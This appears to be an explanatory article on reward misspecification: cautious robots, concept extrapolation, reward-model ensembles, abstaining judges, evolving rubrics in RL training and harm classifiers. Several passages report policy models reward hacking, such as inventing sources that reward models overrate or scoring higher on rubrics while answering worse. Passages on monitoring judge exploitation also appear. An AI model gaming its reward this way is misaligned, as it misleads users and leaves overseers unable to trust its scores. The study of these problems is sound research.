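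This calculation requires the robot to plan a path for every possible written reward, and a realistic problem has far too many of them. The researchers tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The other treats the written reward as if it were β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces, then applies ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

### Planning for the worst case

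Tracking uncertainty about the reward doesn't help the robot if it maximises the expected reward. Each possible reward is a weighted sum, and their average is another weighted sum with the average weights, so the robot would act as if it were certain of those weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample rewards from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples.

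Suppose that three sampled rewards value a lava cell at −10, +4 and +4, compared with an ordinary cell. The short path crosses three lava cells, and a detour around them costs 4:

| Plan | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava | −30 | 12 | 12 | −2 | −30 |
| Take the detour | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −4 |

A robot that averages the rewards crosses the lava, while one that plans for the worst case takes the detour. If the three rewards are equally likely, the detour yields 2 fewer units of reward on average than crossing. It saves 26 units if lava is bad and loses 16 if lava is good. The researchers acknowledge that their robot avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as it avoids lava.

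The protection disappears if no sampled reward penalises lava. With values of +1, +4 and +4, the worst case for crossing is +3, and the robot drives into the lava. This can happen by chance. If rewards that penalise lava make up a third of the posterior, three random samples all miss them about 30% of the time, and ten samples miss them less than 2% of the time. If they make up only 5%, ten samples miss them 60% of the time. More samples make this less likely, but they can't help if the prior contains no reward that penalises lava.

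The robot's caution also depends on whether it finds the worst case for the whole path or separately for each step. Suppose one sampled reward gives lava −10 and ice +10, while another gives them the opposite values. A path with one cell of each scores 0 under both rewards, so it looks harmless. Taking the worst case at each step gives a total of −20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version much more robust, probably because each dangerous terrain needs a low value under only one of the sampled rewards, whereas the whole-path version needs a single sampled reward that gives all of them low values.

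Worst-case planning also depends on where each reward has its zero. Suppose that one action scores 5 and 3 under two rewards and another scores 1 and 4. The worst cases are 3 and 1, so the robot picks the first action. If each reward is then shifted so that the second action scores 0 under both, the first action scores 4 and −1. The robot now picks the second action, although the ranking under each reward is the same as before. In an early comparison, the researchers got the best results by giving the average features of the training behaviour a score of 0 under each reward. They expect the right zero point to vary by situation.

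### Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on small grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

In the easiest version, the robot had a feature for lava that had never been active in training. In a second version, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training, but one classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. A robot that took the written reward literally could mistake lava for the target. The cautious robot preferred cells that both sensors classified as the target. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one.

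The other two versions are closer to the problem of a missing category, because lava had no feature of its own. Each terrain produced 50-number readings drawn from its own normal distribution. The designer wanted rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, a linear regression on 1,000 examples turned these rewards into weights on the raw readings. The cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as before.

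This works because the training terrains don't determine all 50 weights. The average readings for dirt, grass and target differ in only two directions, so many combinations of weights give nearly the same rewards in training. Lava readings differ in other directions too, so the sampled rewards give different values for lava. If lava had produced readings halfway between those of dirt and grass, all the sampled rewards would have scored it as harmless.

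In the last version, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on its outputs. Every method did much worse. The classifier was closed-set, so there was a fair chance it would label at least one lava cell a target. Classification also removed much of what made lava look unusual before the robot began to reason about rewards. Caution about the reward therefore works better when applied to the raw readings than to a fixed list of labels.

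Lavaland is a toy environment. Its rewards were linear, no human designers took part, and the model of designers' mistakes was simple. The researchers note that if the robot saw terrain as red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would come close to the intended reward.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness et al., 2021) adapted the idea to robots that learn from demonstrations. The method keeps a distribution over the weight of each terrain. If the distribution is nearly flat, as it is for terrain that the demonstrations never crossed, the robot uses the lowest weight allowed. Otherwise it uses the average. This produces one reward before deployment, which reduces the computation needed for planning. In a simulated village, the robot avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three scenarios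 and spent less time on it than rival methods in all three. But the method can represent uncertainty about a terrain's weight only if the robot already has a feature for that terrain.

A robot can also be cautious only until a person resolves its uncertainty about the reward. In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) lets the robot collect a batch of new environments and ask a person which of several rewards works best in each. Until the answers resolve the uncertainty, the robot plans for the worst case or subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. In the lava example, the three values for a cell have a variance of about 43.6. Crossing scores about −15 with a multiple of 0.1, so the robot takes the detour, but −3.3 with a multiple of 0.01, so it crosses. Someone still has to choose the multiple, and so decide how cautious the robot should be.

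### Model splintering

Worst-case planning guards against every sampled reward without determining which one makes the most sense. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, works on that problem. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he uses "model splintering" to describe what happens when the features behind a goal break down in a new situation. Concept extrapolation means extending the goal to that situation.

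In one of Armstrong's examples, an AI system receives pictures of smiling people labeled "happy" and unsmiling people labeled "sad", with the labels written on the pictures. It gets a reward for the happy pictures. Expression and text always agree in training, so the system doesn't need to distinguish them. It then gains the ability to change the text, and unsmiling faces appear with "happy" written on them. Armstrong wants the system to notice that expression and text no longer always agree, and to generate two candidate rewards, one for smiles and one for the word "happy".

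The system can then ask a person which candidate is right, choose one itself, or look for a compromise. Suppose it has ten units of effort to divide between s smiles and t words. It could score 10 on either candidate alone, but the average of the two, (s + t)/2, is 5 however it divides its effort. If each unit of effort produced both a smile and a word, the average could reach 10, and the ambiguity would be harmless. The gap between 10 and 5 measures how much is at stake in the choice, and a large gap is a good reason to ask.

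Armstrong suggests compromising between the candidate rewards by giving each diminishing returns, for example by adding their logarithms. The sum log s + log t is highest when s and t are both 5, so neither reward falls to zero. Asking a person is still better when one is available, because half the effort in this compromise goes into writing "happy" on pictures.

Even if smiles are the right answer at first, they may later stop being a reliable sign of happiness. A smile usually accompanies happiness, but someone with a paralysed face can be happy without smiling, and a system that can influence faces could make people smile when they aren't happy. Smiles would then need the same treatment as the written text.

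Daniel Filan, who conducted the interview, objected that the candidate rewards will always include absurd ones. For example, the data can't rule out that someone who wants a high bank balance will want a low one once the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length. After that point, this reward is the exact opposite of always wanting a high balance, so no compromise can satisfy both. Armstrong conceded that conservative combinations don't work for directly opposed values. He proposed ignoring a sudden reversal unless something in the person's behaviour hints at it, much as scientists ignore the possibility that a law of nature will reverse on some future date.

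That answer is reasonable for blockchains, but Filan pointed out that some new features matter enormously, such as whether people are still conscious. Armstrong agreed that people use their own judgement to tell which new features matter. A system that extrapolates human values therefore needs some of those values to begin with, or a person to consult. Armstrong also said that his mathematical framework can describe both successful and failed extrapolation. He thinks how often extrapolation works is mostly an experimental question.

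### Diversify, then disambiguate

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could sort these pictures perfectly by either animal or background. With ordinary training, it usually learns to use whichever is easier.

The method trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head must classify the labelled pictures correctly, but the heads' predictions must be statistically independent on unlabelled pictures from the new setting, which might include cows in the desert. The training loss measures the dependence between predictions by their mutual information, which is zero when one head's prediction carries no information about another's.

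Mutual information is a better choice than simple disagreement. If two heads each answer "cow" half the time, their mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69, whether they always agree or always disagree, because each answer determines the other in both cases. The loss therefore discourages a head that merely reverses the other's answers, the kind of absurd candidate Filan described. Independent answers suggest that the heads use different features.

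The method chooses a head by having a person label the pictures on which the heads disagree most. One label for a cow in the desert may be enough. Lee and colleagues tested the method on datasets in which a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly. With four labels from the new setting, it performed better than two methods that retrained the network on 128 such labels.

The method depends heavily on the unlabelled pictures. Without any cows in the desert, nothing in training would push the heads to separate animal from background. Armstrong reached the same conclusion from experiments with pairs of handwritten digits, one above the other. If every training image has two zeros or two ones, a classifier could use either digit, or any curve in either digit. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one show that the useful distinction is between top and bottom.

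Both heads may also have learned the wrong rule. With two classes and two heads, exactly one head is right about any picture on which they disagree, so a single label always favours one of them. More labels would expose the problem, since neither head would do well on them. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found that this method and a similar one depend heavily on the type of network and its pretraining. Adding more heads did not make up for using the second-best network.

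*Diversify and Disambiguate* chooses between labels, but its approach can also be applied to rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) applies a concept extrapolation algorithm to a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. Standard agents learn to run right and ignore a coin placed elsewhere. The new agent continued learning, without receiving rewards, in levels where the coin had moved. It developed two candidate rewards and then pursued the coin. However, the game has only one important ambiguity, and the agent could explore the new levels before it had to perform well in them.

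### Matching new objects to familiar ones

A robot can sometimes choose between ways to extend a learned reward without new labels if it can work out what the person was trying to do. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot later sees modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber. The scrubber looks most like a paintbrush, and "toothbrush" is the most similar word, but the person would want the clay for the class.

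The method gives a language model the person's demonstrations together with ordinary movements in the same scenes, such as shortest paths. The language model describes what distinguishes them, for example "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the language model classifies it as relevant or irrelevant to that purpose. A relevant object takes the place of the training object with the same role, so the robot treats the clay as a paintbrush. Irrelevant objects become "distractors". The old reward then scores the translated scene without retraining.

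The researchers tested this with a simulated robot arm on four tasks and more than 50 new objects. For pairs of paths, they checked how often the reward was higher for the one the person would prefer. Their method beat the next best alternative by 20% on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping around a spill. The alternatives matched objects by appearance, by name, or with the same language model but no stated purpose. On a real robot arm, the method also correctly favoured packing the clay and putting away a phone as a valuable.

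A language model did worse without the purpose, which shows that the purpose supplies useful information. However, the method can only reuse preferences that the robot already has. A leaking bottle of ink is an art supply, so the robot would probably treat it like a paintbrush and pack it. The method also treats any object unrelated to the purpose as a distractor, so it tends to ignore a dangerous object that inverse reward design would tend to avoid.

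Amin and colleagues also warn that the language model may describe the purpose too broadly or too narrowly, and that the method does not yet abstain when uncertainty is high. They gave the system written descriptions of the objects and scenes, so they did not test for mistakes in recognising them.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models can easily get several candidate rewards by training reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Pessimistic scoring then uses the lowest score in the group, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

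Suppose three reward models all give an ordinary answer a score of 2, and give an answer with invented sources scores of 5, 5 and −1. The second answer's average is 3, so a policy model that maximises the average learns to invent sources. The pessimistic rule uses the lowest score, −1, so it ranks the ordinary answer higher. If the third model also gives the answer with invented sources a 5, the pessimistic rule ranks that answer higher too, and the models' agreement makes the score look reliable.

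How well pessimism works therefore depends on how independent the models' errors are. If each of five models independently had a 20% chance of overrating invented sources, all five would do so only 0.03% of the time. But the models learned from the same comparisons, so if the raters preferred answers with citations and never checked whether the sources existed, all five are likely to make the same mistake.

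In 2023, Thomas Coste and three co-workers tested pessimistic scoring against a "gold" reward model, as in the earlier overoptimization experiments. It almost eliminated overoptimization, both when they selected the best of many responses and in reinforcement learning with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. Later that year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported a less favourable result. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors.

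More recent work hasn't overturned that conclusion. The 2025 adversarial training described earlier searches for disagreement between two reward models, so it can't find an error that both share. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) reviews the literature and concludes that ensembles improve robustness but leave blind spots that a policy can exploit.

Their own experiment suggests that shared gaps might be common. They trained ten different language models as reward models on one dataset of human preferences, and every one had an AUROC below 0.74. All ten improved when the researchers supplied four simple measurements, including the length of a response and whether it was a refusal, and the best reached 0.84. Evidently, none of the ten had made full use of the information in the text. The experiment did not test whether the models made the same mistakes on the same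 responses, and some of the remaining error probably comes from disagreement among the raters.

Pessimistic scoring also has the same problem as the cautious robot, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary for each prompt. If one member of the ensemble scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others do, the lowest score will nearly always be that member's, and the others will have almost no effect. Subtracting each member's average score for the prompt avoids this.

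### Judges that abstain

A language model that judges answers can decline to give a verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) studies judges that decide whether an answer to a factual question is correct. The judge's uncertainty is the entropy of its verdict, which is 0.69 when the judge gives "true" a probability of 50% and 0.20 when it gives 95%. If the uncertainty is below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. If the uncertainty of the new verdict is above a second threshold, the system abstains.

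The researchers choose the thresholds using a calibration set of questions whose correct verdicts are known. For each pair of thresholds, they count the accepted verdicts and the errors among them, then compute an upper bound on the true error rate with 95% confidence. With 10 errors in 100 accepted verdicts, the bound is about 16%. Even with no errors, the bound is below 5% only if there are at least 59 accepted verdicts. The system uses the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping the bound within the allowed error rate.

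They tested four small judges on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The average error rate among accepted verdicts stayed within the allowed rate in every combination. The next table gives the share of verdicts accepted from one judge when the allowed error rate was 20%:

| Dataset | Without web search | With web search | With web search and corrected thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 93% |
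| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 30% |

Not all of the large gain from searching comes from the evidence. On HotpotQA, the researchers also ran the second prompt with the space for search results left empty, and the system accepted 57% of verdicts. Stricter error limits also leave most questions without a verdict. At an allowed error rate of 10%, the judge with web search gave a verdict on only 4% of HotpotQA questions, and at 5% it gave practically none.

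The last column matters because the basic guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, whereas the system searches through many pairs, and some will look safe by luck. Correcting for the search restores the guarantee but can remove most of the verdicts. Badshah and colleagues argue that this correction is much too strict, since neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same answers. In their tests the uncorrected version stayed within its limits, though it lacks the formal guarantee.

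The guarantee also requires the calibration questions to be independent samples from the same distribution as the questions the judge is later used on. The task, the judge and the model that writes the answers must stay the same, and web search must remain about as helpful as it was during calibration. The researchers tested the web search condition by repeating the searches three months later. Many of the results had changed, but the error rates stayed within their limits.

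Someone must also know which calibration verdicts are right. In the main experiments, another language model decided this by comparing each answer with reference answers, so the guarantee is about agreement with that model. When the researchers instead required an exact match with a reference answer, another judge's coverage on Natural Questions at an allowed error rate of 15% fell from 56% to zero.

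New categories violate the assumption about the distribution. Suppose a judge is wrong in 8% of accepted verdicts, within a limit of 10%. A new kind of question then makes up 5% of accepted cases, and the judge is confidently wrong about all of them. The overall error rate rises to 0.95 × 8% + 5%, or 12.6%. The limit also gives little protection to rare categories in the calibration set, because it applies to the average. The judge could be wrong about every case in a category that makes up 1% of verdicts and still meet the limit.

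Using such a judge as a reward model would cause further problems. Training changes the model that writes the answers, and Badshah and colleagues state that any such change requires new calibration. Developers would also have to decide what reward to give when the judge abstains. If a wrong answer earns −1 and an answer the judge abstains on earns 0, a policy model that can't find the right answer gets a higher reward for writing something the judge can't check than for writing an answer the judge marks wrong.

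## Adding scoring criteria while a model is being trained

Developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a judge model check a response against each one instead of giving a single verdict on the whole answer. This suits tasks without an answer key, such as medical advice or essays. A missing criterion is also easy to add once someone notices it. Researchers have recently begun to let language models add criteria during training.

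### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion has a weight w, which is negative if the criterion describes something to avoid. The judge's verdict s is 1 if the description fits the response and 0 if it doesn't. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which any negative total counts as zero:

reward = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose someone asks how to get coffee out of a wool jumper, and two responses get these verdicts:

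| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends cold water | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Says to blot the stain | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends a detergent for wool | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends bleach | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Both responses get 10/10. But response B also recommends a hot tumble dryer, which would shrink the jumper, and no criterion mentions heat. If the developer adds "avoids recommending heat" with a weight of 5, A still gets full marks while B drops to 10/15, or 0.67.

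The methods in this section all train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy model writes several responses to a prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Responses with a positive result become more likely. Under the original rubric, A and B both get zero, so the policy learns nothing from comparing them. With the new criterion, in a group of three responses like A and one like B, each response like A gets +0.58 and the one like B gets −1.73.

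A criterion is saturated when every response in the group gets full marks on it. Once all the old criteria are saturated, the weight of a single new one doesn't matter, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. A weight of 0.5 on the heat criterion would give the same +0.58 and −1.73. A trivial new criterion can therefore influence training as strongly as an important one.

### What happens when a rubric is incomplete

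In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons a rubric score can mislead. The judge may credit a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave something out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with fixed rubrics, then had three frontier models compare its answers from before and after training.

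In the medical run with a strong training judge, the frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to accuracy or to avoiding unwanted content. Listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational.

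### OnlineRubrics

Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, introduced OnlineRubrics, which looks for missing criteria at every training step. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. The current policy writes eight responses, and a reference policy writes eight more. The reference is either the model before training or the policy from the previous step.
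2. A language model compares the responses in pairs. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with weights. Its instructions also tell it to look for reward hacking.
3. The language model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. A judge scores the current policy's responses on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Comparing responses from policies A and B could reveal the tumble dryer recommendation, but not if every response from both policies included it, because the two would not differ on it.

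Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the direction of training is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, and that the existing rubric contains some of them with the right weights. It does not cover the case where a new criterion is wrong.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,500 general prompts, and separately on 1,864 science and mathematics prompts. People had written a rubric for each prompt. One baseline used only these rubrics. Another added criteria that the language model wrote after seeing a single response from the reference policy. In the next table, the first three columns come from the general prompts and the last from the science and mathematics prompts:

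| Training | AlpacaEval win rate | Same, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard win rate | GPQA-Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Criteria from single responses added | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% | 33.6% |
| OnlineRubrics, original model as reference | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 37.6% |
| OnlineRubrics, previous step as reference | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% | 38.1% |

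On AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, the researchers report gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics. After adjusting for answer length, the gains shrink to between 2.4 and 3.5 points, so longer answers probably explain much of the original improvement. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers, the gain is at most 1.9 points, or about four questions out of 198.

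The single-response baseline also scored close to the two versions of OnlineRubrics on the human-written rubrics for general prompts, with 62.9 against 62.7 and 63.2. It did worse on the outside benchmarks, but that doesn't prove that comparing responses caused the difference, because the baseline was never given the current policy's responses and so couldn't detect faults that appeared during training.

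### Generated and expert-written criteria

HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations, allows a demanding comparison with experts. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained on 4,000 of these conversations and tested on the 1,000 hardest.

The method trains a rubric generator alongside the policy. Both use the same base model, each with its own set of added weights. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the generator writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer under every rubric. The policy's reward is its average score. The generator gets a higher reward if its rubrics distinguish between the answers, cover varied qualities, resemble the physicians' rubric, and help the policy revise its answers to score higher on the physicians' rubric.

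| Training | HealthBench score, 4 billion parameters | HealthBench score, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.62 | 14.40 |
| Physicians' rubrics, fixed | 15.82 | 20.47 |
| OnlineRubrics | 5.92 | 20.23 |
| EvoRubrics | 20.80 | 22.97 |

EvoRubrics beat the physicians' rubrics at both model sizes, but it had learned from those rubrics, so the result doesn't show that experts are unnecessary. A version trained without those rubrics scored 18.85 with the smaller model. But on a second medical benchmark, that version scored 11.32, below the untrained model's 15.14.

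Some of the gain also doesn't come from updating the criteria during training. When Ding and colleagues froze the generator, its rubrics still worked better than the physicians'. They suggest that a policy may learn more easily from criteria written by its own base model. All of these numbers are uncertain, because each experiment ran only once and there is a large gap between the two OnlineRubrics results.

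### The effect of changing the criteria

*DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed and changing criteria on agents that complete tasks in simulated apps. For each task, GPT-5.4 proposes criteria based on the instructions, adds more after reading each of six attempts, and merges duplicates. The method then drops every criterion that all six attempts passed.

DRACO also assigns credit to individual steps. The judge cites the steps that led to each verdict, and training concentrates the reward or penalty on them. For example, if an attempt has four steps of equal length and a GRPO score of −1, ordinary training applies −1 to every step. If the judge cites only the third step for failures and the others for passes, DRACO applies −4 to the third step and nothing to the rest.

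Unit tests measured how many tasks the agents completed, and the researchers never used those tests in DRACO's training:

| Criteria | Credit for individual steps | 168 standard tasks | 417 harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 69.4% | 49.7% |
| Fixed | No | 81.1% | 60.5% |
| Fixed | Yes | 81.9% | 59.4% |
| Changing | No | 82.1% | 59.3% |
| Changing | Yes | 85.3% | 61.5% |

Changing the criteria alone gained one point on the standard tasks and lost 1.2 on the harder ones. Most of the benefit appeared only when this was combined with credit for individual steps. This makes sense, because a criterion based on a particular attempt is more likely to identify the step that went wrong. Training on random rewards reached 74.0% on the standard tasks, so part of the improvement over the untrained model may not come from the criteria.

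*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a revision more directly. The researchers trained a small model to write video scripts in three styles, with one shared rubric per style. When they first revised each rubric, they continued training from the same checkpoint twice, once with the original rubric and once with the revised one, keeping the data, its order and the random state identical. Averaged over the three styles, the revised rubric's advantage on a 100-point scale grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20.

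That is fairly good evidence that the revisions caused an improvement, though the improvement was small and tested from only three starting points. RARE's main version makes larger changes. It gives each prompt its own rubric and replaces up to three criteria when all eight scripts in a group get full marks on them, leaving the other criteria unchanged. This version scored 75.80, compared with 71.98 for fixed rubrics.

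Replacement criteria that penalised flaws gained 3.82 points over fixed rubrics, compared with 1.98 for those that rewarded good qualities. This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics contain too few penalties. Two other methods with changing criteria, which the researchers adapted to the same task, did worse than fixed rubrics.

### New faults and finer versions of old ones

An added criterion may cover a fault the rubric missed, or it may only divide an existing criterion into smaller parts. A chemistry example from Rezaei and colleagues contains both kinds. The prompt asks for an economical plan to make a compound from glyoxal, and OnlineRubrics added 13 criteria to the human-written list. Five closely resemble criteria already on the list, including the use of glyoxal and the hazards of each step, so the reward now partly counts these twice. Others are new, such as monitoring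 the reaction, purifying the product and not switching languages mid-response. But the instructions for proposing criteria mention language switching, so the researchers had already identified that fault.

In one of RARE's examples, all eight scripts for a ghost story included every element the user had requested. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script scored zero because it called the ghost a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained. The original criterion would not have caught this. Still, a coherent plot is a familiar requirement for a story, and a language model has probably been trained on plenty of criticism that mentions it.

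Other methods mostly make existing criteria more precise. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the share of criteria that were only labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, and the share with concrete expected values rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. For a problem about a rectangle, a late version of the rubric specifies the exact substitution and the resulting quadratic. This detail helps the judge award partial credit, but it doesn't make the rubric cover a new kind of fault.

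These examples suggest that language models can find omissions when they have already learned about the missing quality. It is much less clear whether they can discover a fault that nobody has described, as it was when language models named new categories of text. A more direct test would remove a criterion from an expert's rubric, train a policy to exploit the gap, and check whether the method restores the criterion.

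### Who checks the new criteria

Most of the checking of new criteria is automatic. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a "birth check" that rejects new criteria unlikely to help diagnose an agent's failures. Those that pass go on probation, and the system later promotes or retires them. DRACO keeps a criterion if at least one attempt failed it, and EvoRubrics rewards criteria that separate good scores from bad ones.

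Such checks test whether a criterion is useful for training, not whether it is right. A criterion such as "Mentions the colour of the jumper" would separate some responses from others, and so would one based on a false medical claim. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that people would have to validate DRACO's criteria, but leave this to future work. EvoRubrics does compare its criteria with the physicians', but this may penalise a good criterion that the physicians didn't think of.

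It also matters which models propose the criteria, apply them and evaluate the result:

| Method | Proposes criteria | Judges during training | Evaluates the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | o3-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini with human-written rubrics, other models, questions with known answers |
| EvoRubrics | The model in training | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 with physicians' rubrics |
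| DRACO | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | Unit tests |
| RARE | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7-Plus | GPT-5.4 with fixed criteria, a second model, human raters |

When one model proposes the criteria and applies them, it can miss the same fault twice. If it doesn't recognise that a source is invented, it won't write a criterion about the source or penalise it under a general criterion for accuracy. Using two different models may not be enough. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as a strong one, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions. For example, both often gave credit when only half of a two-part criterion was met.

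A model can be too lenient when it judges its own work. Gandhi and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with the policy model as the judge, which cut the cost of judging from $1,607 to $316. The agent then completed 81.1% of the standard tasks, compared with 85.3% when GPT-5.4 was the judge. In a simpler version of the setup, the policy model passed 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed, and failed only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed. Ding and colleagues warn that their shared base model could amplify biases in the same way.

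*Rubric Dropout* (2026) offers a way to monitor how far a policy has learned to exploit the training judge's errors. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same responses to unfamiliar prompts. The measure is the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as satisfied. Because both judges use the same rubric, comparing them can't reveal a criterion that the rubric is missing.

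DRACO's unit tests are the most independent evaluation in the table, and they show only a small gain from changing criteria alone. RARE's main score comes from the same model that wrote the new criteria and may be biased towards that model's preferences, so the human check is important. Five computer science students compared 60 pairs of scripts, and the majority preferred RARE in 38 and fixed rubrics in 13. On two other writing and general benchmarks, scored by different models, the gains were small, from 8.26 to 8.34 on a ten-point scale and from 4.15 to 4.26 on a five-point scale.

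### A changing target

Adding criteria makes it harder to tell whether the policy is improving. Suppose a response to the jumper question gets 10/10 early in training. After the heat criterion is added to the rubric, a later response that recommends heat gets 10/15. The score has fallen from 1 to 0.67, but the early response might have recommended heat too, in which case it would also get 10/15 under the new rubric.

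Developers need scores from different training steps to be comparable when they plot progress, choose a checkpoint or decide when to stop. GRPO doesn't, because it compares responses only within a group. In DRACO's training, agents scored with a fixed rubric passed 94.8% of its criteria on average, and the rubric stopped providing much information after about 25 steps. The full method's agents passed only 74.2% of their changing criteria, although they ended up completing more tasks. When the researchers rescored those agents' attempts with the fixed rubric, the pass rate was 91.3%.

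RARE keeps the number of criteria and the maximum points constant, so its rewards always range from 0 to 1. The meaning of a reward can still change, since 0.9 under a harder criterion is a better result than 0.9 under an easier one. New criteria also become saturated. Tian and colleagues followed 846 of them into the second pass through the data, and all eight scripts received full marks on 24.5% of these.

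When a criterion is replaced, the reward also no longer covers the old requirement. At the end of RARE's training, 90.4% of newly written scripts still got full marks on the criteria that RARE had replaced for their prompts, so 9.6% fell short on at least one. OnlineRubrics avoids this by always keeping the human-written criteria, though it starts its own list of additions from scratch at every step.

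*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) borrows a method from educational testing. A network estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates strong responses from weak ones, and the reward is the level of quality that best explains all the verdicts. This could in principle put scores from different rubrics on one scale, much as examiners compare students who took different tests. But the network keeps updating its estimates from the current policy's responses, so a criterion can start to look easier just because the policy has improved. The method also assumes that all the criteria measure a single quality, which seems doubtful when one rewards completeness and another rewards brevity.

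Developers can track progress with a fixed set of criteria that they never use for training, as the OnlineRubrics and RARE experiments did. A fixed set won't show improvement on a fault discovered later, so developers would also have to rescore saved responses from earlier checkpoints under the new criteria. Even that comparison can be biased against the current policy if the method kept those criteria because the policy's latest responses had failed them. Scoring new responses from both the earlier and current checkpoints would be less biased but would require more calls to the judge.

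## Classifiers of harm and cheating that work from a fixed list

Developers also use rubric-like lists to catch harm and cheating. A safety classifier labels prompts, outputs or actions as harmful or harmless, often by category of harm. A reward-hacking detector flags attempts that earn a high reward without doing the task. These systems can block a user's request or cancel a model's reward, so a category missing from the list can have immediate effects.

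### How a list of harms becomes a classifier

Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEVISION*, built an image classifier that uses a taxonomy of harms, which is a list of categories with definitions. It has nine categories of harm, including hate, violence, sexual content and cruelty to animals, plus a "safe" category. To find training examples, they started with a huge public collection of web images and used a smaller classifier, trained on harmful images collected by hand, to pick out candidates. Four vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, then compared each candidate with the definition of its category. Only images that all four approved stayed in the dataset.

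An image therefore counts as harmful in training only if it matches a definition. Other kinds of harmful images will be missing from the harmful examples and might end up among the safe ones. Requiring all four models to agree probably also removes many borderline images, which are the most useful examples for training a classifier.

A category can be on the list and still have few training examples. Of the 524,875 training images, 324,322 are sexual, while only 369 show cruelty to animals and 250 show self-harm.

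A classifier with a short list of categories can fail completely on images outside those categories. Xu and colleagues tested NudeNet, a nudity detector, on six collections of images. Its accuracy was 44% on the sexual images and zero on the other five collections, which included weapons, cigarettes and violence.

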